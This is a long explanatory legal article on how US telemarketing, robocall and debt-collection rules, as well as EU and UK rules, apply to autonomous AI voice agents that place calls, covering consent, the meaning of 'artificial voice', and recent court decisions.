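# Telemarketing and Debt-Collection Call Rules Applied to Autonomous AI Callers

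## The call rules and the callers they were written for

Telemarketing and debt-collection call rules protect consumers from unwanted business calls by setting out whom a business may call, how often and at what hours, and what the caller must tell the person who answers. The United States has the most detailed rules and the most lawsuits about them. Its lawmakers and agencies wrote most of these rules with two kinds of caller in mind, a person at a desk and a machine that plays a recording.

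Companies now also use software that places calls, holds conversations in a synthetic voice and, in some products, chooses when to try again. Such software is an autonomous outreach agent ("the agent"). The business it calls for is the deployer, and the company that supplies the software is the platform. Like a recording, the agent can call thousands of people at once, but it also responds to what they say. Some call rules apply to it without difficulty, while others depend on a person somewhere in the process, for instance to hear a refusal and remember it.

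### How an autonomous outreach agent works

A campaign begins with a contact list of names and telephone numbers, along with anything else the deployer knows, such as a customer's overdue balance, the date the person agreed to calls, or an earlier request not to be called. A scheduler chooses whom to call next and when, either by following fixed settings, such as a retry four hours after an unanswered call, or by ranking the entries by how likely each person is to pick up. A dialler then places the call and classifies the result as a live person, a voicemail greeting or no answer.

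Each time someone speaks, speech recognition turns the sound into text, a language model produces a reply by following written instructions called a prompt, and speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. Newer models do all of this in one step. Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025), in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, built a Thai-speaking sales agent on a Google model that takes in audio and returns audio. The older design produces a transcript as a by-product, but a deployer using the newer one has to arrange for a transcript or a recording to have evidence of what was said.

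When the call ends, the software records the outcome, a summary, any promise to pay, a time to call back, and any request to stop calling. The scheduler uses that record to set the next attempt, so if the software files "don't ring me again" under "call back later", the person will get another call.

The Thai system also shows that a deployer can make an agent more persistent with everyone it calls by editing a few sentences of its instructions. The team sampled about 1,000 recorded calls, sorted them by the quality of the salesperson, and studied a few dozen of the best to extract product facts, answers to common objections and ways of closing a sale. They put these into a single prompt along with the compliance rules, which included an instruction to offer removal from the call list to anyone who asks. Seven evaluators then scored recordings of human and AI calls without knowing which was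 which. The agent matched the humans at introducing itself and explaining the product, but did worse at handling objections and driving the sale, partly because it gave way too often when customers talked. The team softened the instruction to be polite and made booking an appointment the explicit goal. After these changes and light further training, the scores for objection handling and sales drive rose by roughly 20%. However, the customers were actors following scripts, and the scorecard measured salesmanship and had no category for obeying call rules.

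Predictive diallers have picked the next number for call centres for decades, placing more calls than the staff can take and connecting only those that someone answers. But a supervisor still decided how often to retry an account, and the person on the line judged whether the right customer had answered, whether "not now" meant later or never, when to give up, and what to write in the file. An AI caller now makes these choices within whatever limits its deployer has set. Humans still choose the call list and the prompt, but they may never hear an individual call.

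### Four bodies of rules

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) in 1991, after complaints about unsolicited faxes and machines that dialled homes and played recorded sales messages. Section 227(b) of the act applies to calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, or an autodialer, whether or not the caller is selling anything. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the act, calls these "robocalls". Its draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), restates the basic requirement that the caller have the recipient's prior express consent, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies. Section 227(c) covers sales calls by both humans and machines, and supports the FCC's rules on the National Do Not Call Registry, the federal list of numbers whose owners have declined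 sales calls.

The TCPA's autodialer restrictions rarely apply to AI agents. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the term "autodialer" to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and an agent working through a customer list doesn't need one. The TCPA's restrictions on artificial voices can still apply, because the FCC ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

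The FCC, state attorneys general, and people who receive the calls can all enforce the act. Private suits account for much of the enforcement because the act provides statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation that a person can recover without proving loss, and because lawyers can combine thousands of small claims in one class action. Tifft (2025), in *After McLaughlin v. McKesson*, an article addressed to defendants, adds that plaintiffs can choose between state and federal courts.

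**The Telemarketing Sales Rule.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted this rule in 1995, a year after Congress told it to act against fraud in telephone sales. The rule binds sellers and the telemarketers they hire, though some businesses, such as banks, fall outside the FTC's jurisdiction. It overlaps heavily with the TCPA. Public Citizen's *New FTC rule protects businesses from telemarketing fraud* explains that the rule has its own Do Not Call provisions and bans most sales robocalls to consumers, and that the FTC has affirmed that the ban covers cloned voices. An April 2024 notice, *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024), required telemarketers to keep more records. A December notice of the same title extended the rule to calls that consumers make in response to advertisements for technical support. The FTC and the states enforce the rule, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau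 (CFPB) enforces it against financial companies. A private person can sue only over actual losses above $50,000, which rules out nearly everyone who has only received annoying calls.

Congress passed the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) in 1977 to stop abusive collectors, who threatened debtors, called them at night or told their employers about the debts. Regulation F is the CFPB's rule implementing the act. TSI's *Regulation F*, a guide by a collection company, gives the rule's effective date as November 30, 2021, and calls it the most significant update to the framework since 1977. The rule limits call attempts to about seven in seven days and covers text messages and email. It does not replace the TCPA. When the CFPB finished the rule, the credit-union association NAFCU noted that it neither interprets the TCPA nor changes collectors' FCC obligations. A collector that uses an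 AI agent therefore has to satisfy both sets of rules on the same call.

The CFPB, the FTC and debtors can all enforce the FDCPA. According to the law firm Goodwin's review, *Debt Collection and Debt Settlement* (2026), state attorneys general and financial regulators took on more enforcement as the CFPB did less in 2025. California's financial regulator, for example, issued final regulations under the state's licensing act for debt collectors.

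**State telemarketing acts.** Many states have their own statutes on sales calls, and lawyers call the ones that closely copy the TCPA "mini-TCPAs". Florida gave consumers a right to sue under its Telephone Solicitation Act in 2021, soon after *Duguid* narrowed the federal definition of an autodialer, and Texas extended its statute to text messages in 2025. Plaintiffs often bring state and federal claims together. A proposed class action from July 2026, reported in Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*, accuses a Michigan-based law firm and two affiliates of violating federal and Texas law by using AI-generated calls to find clients.

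### Debt collectors and creditors

The FDCPA binds debt collectors, meaning companies whose main business is collecting debts or that regularly collect debts owed to someone else. It generally doesn't cover a creditor that collects its own debts in its own name. A hospital can therefore call a patient about an unpaid bill more often than Regulation F would allow, but a collection agency that takes over the bill must follow the regulation's limits. The FDCPA does cover a creditor that collects its own debts under a name suggesting that a third party is collecting them.

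Congress reasoned in 1977 that a creditor will treat its customers well because it wants to keep them, while an outside collector will probably never deal with the debtor again. Banks have defended this distinction since. When the CFPB issued Regulation F, the ABA Banking Journal (2020) wrote that restrictions left out of the final rule would have created considerable legal uncertainty for banks contacting customers in the early stages of delinquency.

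AI agents complicate the distinction between creditors and outside collection agencies. A hospital and an agency can use the same software, voice and script, and the debtor may not notice any difference. Creditors have hired outside agencies partly because calling takes staff. If AI agents make it cheap to keep the work in-house for longer, more collection calls will come from companies that the FDCPA does not bind.

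Some state and local rules already cover creditors as well as collection agencies. California's main collection statute does, and a New York City rule that took effect on September 1, 2026, covers creditors in some cases. According to the law firm Orrick's *New York City adopts expanded debt collection rule effective Sept. 1* (2026), an original creditor becomes a "debt collector" once it tries to collect after it has stopped sending periodic bills or has demanded the whole balance at once. It may then make no more than three contact attempts per account in seven days.

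The table sets the four bodies of rules against three ordinary calls.

| Rules | Sales call | Call by a debt collector | Call by a creditor about its own debt | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCPA (1991) | Consent needed for an artificial voice or autodialer; Do Not Call rules apply | Consent needed for an artificial voice or autodialer, with some exemptions; Do Not Call rules do not apply | Same as for a debt collector | FCC, state attorneys general, the called person |
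| Telemarketing Sales Rule (1995) | Applies to most sellers and telemarketers | Does not apply unless the caller also sells something | Same as for a debt collector | FTC, CFPB (financial companies), states; private persons only for losses above $50,000 |
| FDCPA (1977) and Regulation F (in effect 2021) | Do not apply | Apply in full | Generally do not apply if the creditor uses its own name | CFPB, FTC, the called person |
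| State telemarketing acts (various years) | Apply, on terms that vary by state | Usually do not apply; state collection laws may | Usually do not apply; some state and city collection rules do | State authorities; in some states the called person |

A collection call can become a sales call. If an agent calls about a late payment and then offers the customer a new loan, the rules for sales calls apply. A language model told to be helpful and given a list of products in its prompt might do this, though a human collector on a fixed script seldom would.

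### Why FCC interpretations no longer bind courts

Much of what a caller must do under the TCPA comes from FCC orders that go beyond the text of the statute, such as the 2024 ruling on AI voices and the FCC's position since 2003 that a text message is a call. Because of two recent Supreme Court decisions, companies can no longer treat such orders as settled law.

From 1984, under *Chevron* deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The FCC had further protection under the Hobbs Act, however, which gives the federal courts of appeals exclusive power to determine the validity of FCC orders. Seven of those courts had concluded that federal trial courts had to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA.

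*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) removed that protection as well. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's history of the case, a McKesson subsidiary sent unsolicited fax advertisements to medical practices, and one of them sued in 2013 on behalf of all the recipients. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled that the act did not cover faxes received through online services. The district court considered itself bound by that ruling, dismissed those claims and decertified the class, which left the plaintiff with $6,000 for twelve faxes. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that a district court must interpret the statute under ordinary principles, "affording appropriate respect to the agency's interpretation".

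Appropriate respect means that a judge reads the FCC's reasoning and follows it if it is persuasive. A careful and consistent interpretation carries more weight than a bare assertion, but the judge can reject either. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to expressly delegate a question to an agency, and the TCPA directs the FCC to write the Do Not Call rules, so those rules still exist and the FCC can still enforce them. However, a court hearing a case under them now decides for itself what the statute covers and who may sue.

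The change helps both plaintiffs and defendants. The plaintiff in *McLaughlin* was a small practice trying to avoid an FCC ruling that favoured the sender. Since then, defendants have used the change more, especially in disputes over whether a text message is a "telephone call". The phrase matters because section 227(c)(5) lets a consumer sue over Do Not Call violations only after receiving "more than one telephone call within any 12-month period" (quoted in Kirkland & Ellis, *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Calls”*, 2026).

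District courts disagreed almost at once about whether texts are calls under this provision. On July 21, 2025, a month after *McLaughlin*, a federal court in Illinois held that they are not, and a federal court in Oregon held that they are. The split has persisted. *When Is a Text a Call?* (Backman and Taub, 2026) describes a Louisiana ruling that texts are calls, and *Federal Court Says TCPA’s Do-Not-Call Provision Does Not Cover Texts*, published by the same lawyers on the same date, reports a Georgia ruling that they are not. McGinley and Scher, in *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are ‘Telephone Calls’ Under TCPA*, cite a count of roughly 18 decisions for consumers and 11 against.

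The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit affirmed the Illinois decision on July 14, 2026, in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*. The judges found that the public in 1991 understood "telephone call" to mean communication by sound. They also noted that Congress had defined "telephone solicitation" as a "telephone call or message" elsewhere in the act, yet wrote only "telephone call" in the provision on lawsuits. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which had argued against deference in earlier cases, welcomed the court's decision to respect the FCC's contrary view without deferring to it. A month before the ruling, a Pennsylvania district court had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same definition, reasoning that "call or message" shows an intention to regulate more than speech. Both readings are reasonable, so the question drew little attention while courts deferred to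 the FCC.

The conflict between *Steidinger* and *Howard v. Republican National Committee* is narrower than the direct conflict McGinley and Scher describe. *Howard*, a January 2026 Ninth Circuit decision, treats texts as calls, but it concerned section 227(b), the robocall provision, and the Seventh Circuit accepted that its own precedents count texts as calls under that provision. An appeal on the Do Not Call question is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, and a decision for consumers there would produce a real split.

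An agent that speaks makes a "telephone call" on anyone's reading, so *Steidinger* does not protect its deployer for voice calls. The decision does matter for the texts that many agents send afterwards, with a payment link or an appointment time. Its method matters more, because a court that asks what the public understood by a phrase in 1991 can ask the same about "artificial voice". Troutman Pepper Locke expects challenges to the FCC's 2024 ruling on those grounds. ZwillGen's *The Rest is Still Unwritten* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit has already departed from the FCC on consent. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* (February 2026), the court held that spoken consent can be enough for a prerecorded sales call, although the FCC's rule requires written consent.

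### Changes in 2026

Regulation F appears not to have been amended during the year. TSI's guide to the rule in 2026 still presents the 2021 version as the one in force. The late-2025 entries in *CFPB Rule Summaries*, a list kept by NASCUS, the association of state credit-union supervisors, include a proposal on which collection companies are large enough for the CFPB to supervise, but nothing on calls. New York City's local rule did not change the federal one.

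The FTC changed the fees in the Telemarketing Sales Rule. From October 1, 2026, a telemarketer pays $85 a year, up from $82, for the Do Not Call numbers in one area code, and at most $23,425 for the whole country. PPC Land's *Telemarketers face $85 per area code* reports that the first five area codes remain free and that the FTC left the rest of the rule unchanged.

On October 1, 2026, the FCC released an order that substantively changed the rules on withdrawing consent to calls. The law firm Wiley summarises it in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). Since November 25, a caller may treat a refusal given in response to an informational robocall, such as a payment reminder, as covering only that category of call. It may also name one exclusive method for withdrawing consent if it discloses the method clearly, whereas callers previously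 had to honour any reasonable method. The order also loosens the conditions for banks' fraud alerts. The FCC is taking comments until December 28 on further changes, including how quickly callers must act on a refusal.

These provisions favour callers, and under *McLaughlin* courts can scrutinise them just as they can the ones that favour consumers. A deployer that ignores a spoken "stop calling me" because it has designated a website for refusals will be following the FCC's rule. But a person who sues over the next call can still ask the court to decide whether the statute lets a caller restrict refusals this way.

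## Whether an AI agent's speech is an "artificial voice"

Congress used the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" in two neighbouring provisions of 47 U.S.C. 227(b)(1). Subparagraph (A) makes it unlawful "to make any call" to a mobile phone, an emergency line or certain other numbers using an autodialer or such a voice. Subparagraph (B) makes it unlawful "to initiate any telephone call to any residential telephone line" using such a voice "to deliver a message". Both provisions have exceptions for consent and emergencies, and (B) also lets the FCC exempt other kinds of call. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for at least $500 per violation.

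Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded". An AI agent composes most of its sentences during the call, so "prerecorded" applies only to the parts that the deployer has stored as audio, such as a standard greeting. For the rest, the consent requirement depends on whether the voice is "artificial".

### The FCC's 2024 ruling

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the existing restrictions on artificial voices cover "current AI technologies that generate human voices". The FCC released it on February 8, a few weeks after a robocall in a cloned voice of President Biden urged New Hampshire voters to skip their primary. It is a declaratory ruling, which explains what the law already means, and it took effect the day it was released.

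Voice cloning and similar tools imitate a human voice, and the commissioners called the resulting messages artificial "because a person is not speaking them". If an AI system plays recorded speech instead, the call uses a prerecorded voice. The commissioners refused to exempt technology that claims to provide the equivalent of a live agent, because they expected unscrupulous businesses to exploit the exemption. They accepted that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy anyone, but still required consent for them so that consumers can choose whether to receive them.

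The commissioners' reasoning applies whether or not the caller deceives anyone or copies a particular person's voice, although most of the ruling's examples are frauds, such as a scammer imitating a grandchild in trouble. When a stock synthetic voice reminds a customer about an unpaid phone bill, no person is speaking, so the deployer needs consent. The ruling covers only outbound calls. If a customer calls the company and an AI agent answers, the company has not made a call.

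Since *McLaughlin*, a court owes the FCC's ruling respect but need not follow it, and the ruling's reasoning has some weaknesses. The commissioners did not have to answer serious opposition, because no commenter opposed their conclusions, which twenty-six state attorneys general and a telephone industry association had requested. The ruling also cites *Trim v. Reward Zone* (9th Cir. 2023), which described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". The plaintiff in *Trim* had received silent text messages, so the court did not have to decide when speech is artificial. Still, the FCC's reading is close to the ordinary meaning of "artificial", and a judge interpreting the term independently could easily reach the same result.

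### Soundboards and the person at the controls

In 2024 the FCC rejected the argument that an AI agent's call counts as a human call if an employee is in charge of the agent. It relied on its earlier decision on soundboards. Soundboard software lets a call-centre worker listen to a customer, choose recorded clips to play in response, and break in to speak directly.

The FTC dealt with soundboards first, under the Telemarketing Sales Rule. Since 2009 the rule has barred sales calls that deliver "a prerecorded message" to anyone who has not agreed in writing to receive them. Call Assistant, a telemarketing firm, asked whether this covered its soundboard calls. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), the FTC's staff replied in a September 2009 letter that the rule did not prohibit such calls, because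 the live agent "controls the content and continuity of what is said", and companies built businesses relying on that letter.

FTC staff withdrew the earlier letter in November 2016. They now thought that soundboard calls delivered a prerecorded message under the rule's plain wording. Customers had also complained of answers that did not fit their questions, even when they asked for a live person, and the FTC had learned that operators often handled several calls at once. A trade group sued. The district court upheld the new letter in April 2017, and the appeals court dismissed the challenge a year later.

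Two companies, NorthStar Alarm Services and Yodel Technologies, then took the question to the FCC. NorthStar argued that a worker who plays many short clips, unlike a machine playing one continuous recording, is not using a prerecorded voice to deliver a message. Yodel asked the FCC to excuse its past calls. According to Manatt's *Sounding Out Stakeholders on Soundboard Technology*, Yodel had relied on the FTC's 2009 letter and on *Moser v. FCC*, a 1995 Ninth Circuit decision, to conclude that the law covered only fully prerecorded calls. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replied that NorthStar had confused a prerecorded message with a prerecorded voice. It argued that Congress restricted the use of a prerecorded voice, so the law covers a call made up of recorded clips even if a person chooses their order.

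The FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau rejected both requests in 2020 (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions*). It held that callers need consent "even if a live agent controls the initial artificial or prerecorded voice message" (quoted in *FCC Declaratory Ruling Reaffirms Consent Standards for Soundboard Technology*). The full Commission applied this reasoning to AI in its 2024 ruling. A deployer therefore cannot avoid the consent requirement by having an employee monitor the agent, approve its replies or choose what it talks about.

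### The argument that a conversation is different

Defenders of AI agents can argue that Congress had a different kind of machine in mind. The recordings used in 1991 played over people and could not answer questions. Mondaq's *Does Use of Soundboard Technology Violate the TCPA* cites Ninth Circuit language about telemarketing calls that "cannot interact with the customer except in preprogrammed ways". An AI agent can answer questions, change the subject and hang up when the customer wants to end the call. On this view, a law aimed at unresponsive machines should not apply to it. FTC staff accepted a similar argument for soundboards in 2009, although in that case a person was listening to the customer.

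The word "artificial" is the main obstacle to arguing that an AI agent's speech falls outside the restriction because the agent responds to the person called. Congress restricted calls using an artificial *or* prerecorded voice, and "prerecorded" would have been enough if Congress had objected only to messages fixed in advance. "Artificial" therefore has to cover some voices that nobody recorded, and a synthetic voice is the obvious example. Companies were already selling speech synthesisers in 1991, so a court could include synthetic speech within the phrase as the public understood it at the time. The word also describes the source of the sound, which is the same however well the software chooses its replies.

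The act's history does not help the deployer much either. Congress found that people considered automated or prerecorded calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". An agent that converses well removes one cause of that nuisance, but it can still call thousands of homes for much less than human callers would cost.

In *Trim*, the Ninth Circuit held that "voice" has its ordinary meaning from 1991, a sound made by the human larynx in speaking. A deployer could argue that its agent has no larynx and therefore no voice, but on that reading an "artificial voice" could not exist, and courts avoid interpretations that make a word in a statute meaningless. Subparagraph (B) leaves deployers a little more room because it covers only a voice used "to deliver a message", and a deployer might argue that an open-ended conversation delivers none. That argument would be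 hard to make about a sales call, and it would not help with mobile phones, because subparagraph (A) has no such words.

The argument that an AI agent's speech falls outside the robocall restrictions is stronger under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which refers to a "prerecorded message" but not an "artificial" one. An agent that composes each sentence during the call has not recorded its message beforehand. But the FTC, which enforces the rule, has said that its robocall ban covers cloned voices, so a seller relying on the narrower wording should expect the agency to dispute that reading.

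As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided since *McLaughlin* whether a conversational agent speaks in an artificial voice, though a trial court order could have gone unnoticed. Shortly after the decision, TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), a post on a lawyers' blog about the act, said that callers still need consent. The suit over AI-generated calls by law firms that Law360 reported in July could raise the issue.

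Existing rulings leave the question open. In March 2025, before *McLaughlin*, a federal court let the suit over the New Hampshire calls go ahead. According to the National Law Review, two of the defendants had argued that they did not initiate the calls and that political calls to landlines need no consent. The National Law Review also describes a 2026 case in which a court dismissed a claim under subparagraph (B) because the only voice in the complaint, other than the plaintiff's, was a live caller's. A plaintiff therefore has to allege facts suggesting that the voice was synthetic, which gets harder as synthetic voices improve.

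Some callers are asking for an exemption instead of disputing the definition of "artificial voice." The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) describes an August 2026 petition by Club for Growth, a conservative political group. The petition asked the FCC to let political callers use prerecorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without prior consent, subject to call limits and opt-outs. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez and two advocacy groups oppose the request, which was still pending in October. If AI voices fell outside the statute, political callers would need the exemption only for prerecorded voices.

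### Calls that mix a person and a machine

Many deployers use both people and agents on the same call. An agent may open the conversation and pass interested customers to a salesperson, or a person may open it and hand the rest to the agent. Whether such a call needs consent depends on whether "make" and "initiate" refer only to how a call begins.

The Ninth Circuit's *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026) is the leading decision. In October 2020 the committee sent Jacob Howard an automated text message with a video attached. The video downloaded automatically and appeared as a still picture of Ivanka Trump with a play button, and her voice would play only if Howard tapped it. The judges agreed that the text was a "call" and that the video contained an artificial or prerecorded voice, but they ruled against him by two votes to one. The majority read "make" and "initiate" in the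 statute as referring to how a call begins, and this call had begun silently.

The majority supported this reading with examples of ordinary telephone calls. If a live caller asks whether the recipient would mind listening to a recorded message or completing an automated survey, a person was on the line when the recipient answered. The majority also noted that businesses play recorded information to customers on hold. It reasoned that if any use of a recorded voice during a call counted, hold music with vocals would be unlawful.

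A federal court in Illinois had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier in *Moore v. Farmers Group*, which Burr's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* summarises. When a live operator called the plaintiff and tried to transfer him, a recording announced that his number was on the Do Not Call list and must not be transferred. The court held that making a call means dialling, placing or initiating it, and dismissed the claim. The facts were unusually favourable to the defendant because the recording had stopped the telemarketing. A court might be less willing to follow *Moore* where an agent delivers the whole sales pitch after a human greeting.

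Judge Johnnie Rawlinson, dissenting in *Howard*, argued that the majority had in effect replaced "make any call using" with "begin any call using", and that judges may not add words to a statute. On her reading, the text message was the call and the video was part of it, so the voice in the video was enough for the statute to apply. She also relied on *Loyhayem v. Fraser Financial*, in which the same court had applied the act to a prerecorded voicemail without asking how the call began.

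Her objection is stronger for subparagraph (A), the provision on mobile phones, than for (B). Subparagraph (A) uses "make," and "making a call" can also describe the whole conversation, whereas "initiate" in (B) can hardly mean anything but to start a call. The majority treated the two verbs as equivalent, as the FCC does in its own rules.

Consumer advocates and lawyers who advise callers have both criticised the decision. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had supported Howard in court, objects to it in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026). TCPAWorld's *Ninth Circuit Appears to Confirm SMS Messages Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026) finds some intuitive sense in the ruling but argues that it conflicts with decisions on prerecorded voicemail, since people also choose whether to play a voicemail. The majority answered that a person who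 plays such a voicemail hears only the recording. TCPAWorld's *ODDBALL* (2026) attacks a footnote in which the majority suggested that anyone who sets a phone to autoplay videos has consented to the recorded voices in all of them.

The table applies the two readings to common arrangements.

| What happens on the call | Consent needed if only the opening counts (*Howard* majority, *Moore*) | Consent needed if any use counts (*Howard* dissent) |
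|---|---|---|
| The agent speaks first, then transfers to a person | Yes | Yes |
| A person speaks first, then hands over to the agent | No | Yes |
| A person speaks first, and a recording plays while the customer is on hold | No | Possibly |
| The agent leaves a voicemail | Yes | Yes |
| A text message carries a recording that the recipient must tap to hear | No | Yes |

When an AI agent opens the call, a later transfer to a person doesn't remove the need for consent on either reading, because the deployer has already made a call with an artificial voice. A voicemail from an agent also needs consent. If the software composes the message on the spot, the message is not prerecorded, but the voice is still artificial.

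Calls that a person opens before an AI agent takes over are harder to classify. *"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback* (Backman and Taub, 2026) describes *Howard* as apparently the first federal appellate decision to draw the line so clearly, and it binds courts only in the western states of the Ninth Circuit. The majority's definition seems to allow a deployer there to hire people to say hello and switch every call to an AI agent seconds later. Its explanation fits this practice less well, because the judges stressed that Howard would hear the voice only if he chose to, and in their survey example the caller first asks for permission. A person who is switched to a machine without being asked has made no such choice. A plaintiff could also argue that the transfer is a new call. In *Moore*, the court considered whether a second "call-within-a-call" had used a recorded voice and found that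 the facts alleged did not show one, which leaves the theory available on other facts. A deployer that relies on *Howard* would be much safer if the greeter asked permission before handing over the call.

The FCC's rulings do not clearly resolve whether a call counts as using an artificial voice when a live caller brings in a machine later. In both 2020 and 2024, the agency wrote about calls "initiated" using an artificial or prerecorded voice and did not discuss this situation. Having a human open the call does not exempt it from the Do Not Call rules or Regulation F.

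Accent-conversion software reproduces a live call-centre worker's words in a different accent a fraction of a second later. The FCC's reasoning supports treating the result as a live voice, since a person is speaking. A plaintiff would answer that the software generates the sound the listener hears. That can't be the whole test, because mobile networks also compress and rebuild speech, and nobody considers an ordinary mobile call artificial. The worker also differs from a soundboard operator, who selects sentences someone else recorded, because the worker chooses and speaks the words during the call.

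A worker who speaks through a clone of another person's voice is in a weaker legal position. The commissioners were particularly concerned about technology that falsely suggests a real person is on the line. Neither the FCC nor any appellate court appears to have ruled on altered live speech, so a careful deployer would obtain consent before using a tool that replaces the speaker's voice entirely.

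### Why the autodialer definition seldom matters

Subparagraph (A) also requires consent for calls made with an autodialer, whatever voice the recipient hears. The act defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. For years plaintiffs argued that the quoted phrase applied only to producing numbers, so any system that dialled automatically from a stored list would qualify.

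The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had no Facebook account but received texts warning of a login to one, which Facebook sent to numbers linked to its users' accounts. The Court held that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator, whether to store numbers or to produce them. An FCC bureau had already moved in that direction. The law firm Wiley's *TCPA Update* describes a ruling that a text platform is not an autodialer if it cannot use such a generator and requires someone to dial manually.

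In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that an autodialer must generate telephone numbers, and that using a number generator to pick from an existing list is not enough. An agent that calls numbers from a customer list therefore normally falls outside the definition of an autodialer, even if an algorithm chooses the order of the calls.

The autodialer definition would add little to most cases about AI callers, because the synthetic voice already triggers the consent requirement. The Court observed in *Duguid* that the act separately prohibits artificial and prerecorded voice calls "irrespective of the type of technology used", as the Ninth Circuit dissent in *Howard* pointed out. The definition matters mainly for text messages an agent sends and for calls that a person opens.

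### The British and European test

European Union law distinguishes automated from live calls by whether a person takes part. Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive (2002) requires prior consent for direct marketing through automated calling systems "without human intervention". An AI agent that dials and sells by itself meets that description, whatever it sounds like. The requirement does not cover calls in which a worker speaks through accent-conversion software, because a person is conducting the call.

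The directive does not specify how much human intervention is enough, so soundboards and handovers are less clear. An employee who starts a campaign of 10,000 calls has intervened in some sense, but if that were enough, the rule would cover almost no calls, because somebody starts every campaign. The case for intervention is stronger when a person takes part in each conversation. On that view, a soundboard call could count as live in Europe even though the FCC treats it as a robocall.

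The classification matters because other sales calls may face looser rules. The directive lets each member state decide whether those calls require consent or only a way to opt out. Germany requires consent for all sales calls to consumers, so a company there gains little by adding a person to the call.

Britain implemented the directive, with different wording, in its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003. Regulation 19 defines an automated calling system as one that can start a series of calls on stored instructions and transmit "sounds which are not live speech". An AI agent fits that definition, and a soundboard may too, even if a person chooses the clips. But the regulation restricts such systems only when they are used for marketing communications "comprising recorded matter". A seller could argue that speech composed during the call is not recorded. That argument is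 difficult to make in the United States, where the law also covers "artificial" voices. If it succeeded in Britain, the stricter consent rule for automated calls would not apply to the agent.

The British and EU rules on automated calls cover only direct marketing. A collection agency in London or Paris that uses an AI agent only to remind people of their debts does not need consent under these rules, though data-protection law still applies. The agency would need the debtor's consent under the TCPA to have the same agent call a mobile phone in Chicago.

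## What consent an AI caller needs

A collection agency needs a debtor's prior express consent before an AI agent calls the debtor's mobile phone, because the AI speaks in an artificial voice. An employee of the agency can dial the same number without that consent. What counts as consent depends on the purpose of the call, the type of line and, since 2025, which court hears the dispute.

### Consent by type of call and line

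The FCC divides artificial-voice calls into telemarketing and informational calls. A telemarketing call encourages someone to buy, rent or invest in something. Informational calls include fraud alerts, delivery notices and, in the FCC's view, calls to collect a debt. Spoken or written consent is enough for an informational call. The FCC has required "prior express written consent" for telemarketing calls since a 2012 order.

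Written consent in this sense is a signed agreement that clearly authorises the seller to deliver sales messages to a stated number using an autodialer or an artificial voice. The agreement must conspicuously disclose what the person is accepting, and the seller cannot require anyone to sign it to make a purchase. An electronic signature is valid, so companies often collect consent through a box or button on a web form.

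The table gives the federal position, assuming that the human caller does not use an autodialer.

| Call | Line | Human caller | Artificial voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketing | Mobile | No consent, unless the number is on the Do Not Call Registry | Written consent under the FCC's rule; spoken consent is enough in the Fifth Circuit |
| Telemarketing | Residential landline | Same as for a mobile | Written consent under the FCC's rule |
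| Debt collection | Mobile | No consent | Spoken or written consent; giving the creditor the number usually counts |
| Debt collection | Residential landline | No consent | No consent for up to three calls in 30 days; spoken or written consent beyond that |
| Other informational | Mobile | No consent | Spoken or written consent, with exemptions for some free-to-receive calls, such as delivery notices |
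| Other informational | Residential landline | No consent | Usually the same as for debt collection |

A salesperson may call a customer whose number is on the Do Not Call Registry for up to 18 months after a purchase, because the rules recognise an "established business relationship". In 2012 the FCC abolished the equivalent exception for prerecorded sales calls to homes, and NCLC (2025) defended that decision in comments to the agency. A company that replaces its sales staff with an AI agent therefore cannot assume that the agent may call the same customers.

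Congress limited the landline provision to residential lines, so an agent that sells to offices over their landlines generally needs no consent under the TCPA. The provision on mobile phones has no such limit, and many small businesses list the owner's mobile number. People also move landline numbers to mobile phones, so the deployer has to check the type of line shortly before each campaign.

### How giving a phone number became consent

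Few debtors have explicitly agreed to calls in an artificial voice. Collectors rely instead on the FCC's view that a person who gives a business a telephone number has agreed to calls at that number, unless the person says otherwise. The agency adopted this view in its first TCPA order, in 1992.

In 2008, at the request of the collectors' trade association ACA International, the FCC ruled that someone who gives a creditor a mobile number, for instance on a credit application, has given prior express consent to calls to that number about the debt. The person must have provided the number during the transaction that led to the debt, and the creditor has to prove that they did. The ruling also treats a call by an outside collector on the creditor's behalf as the creditor's own call, so the consent covers those calls too.

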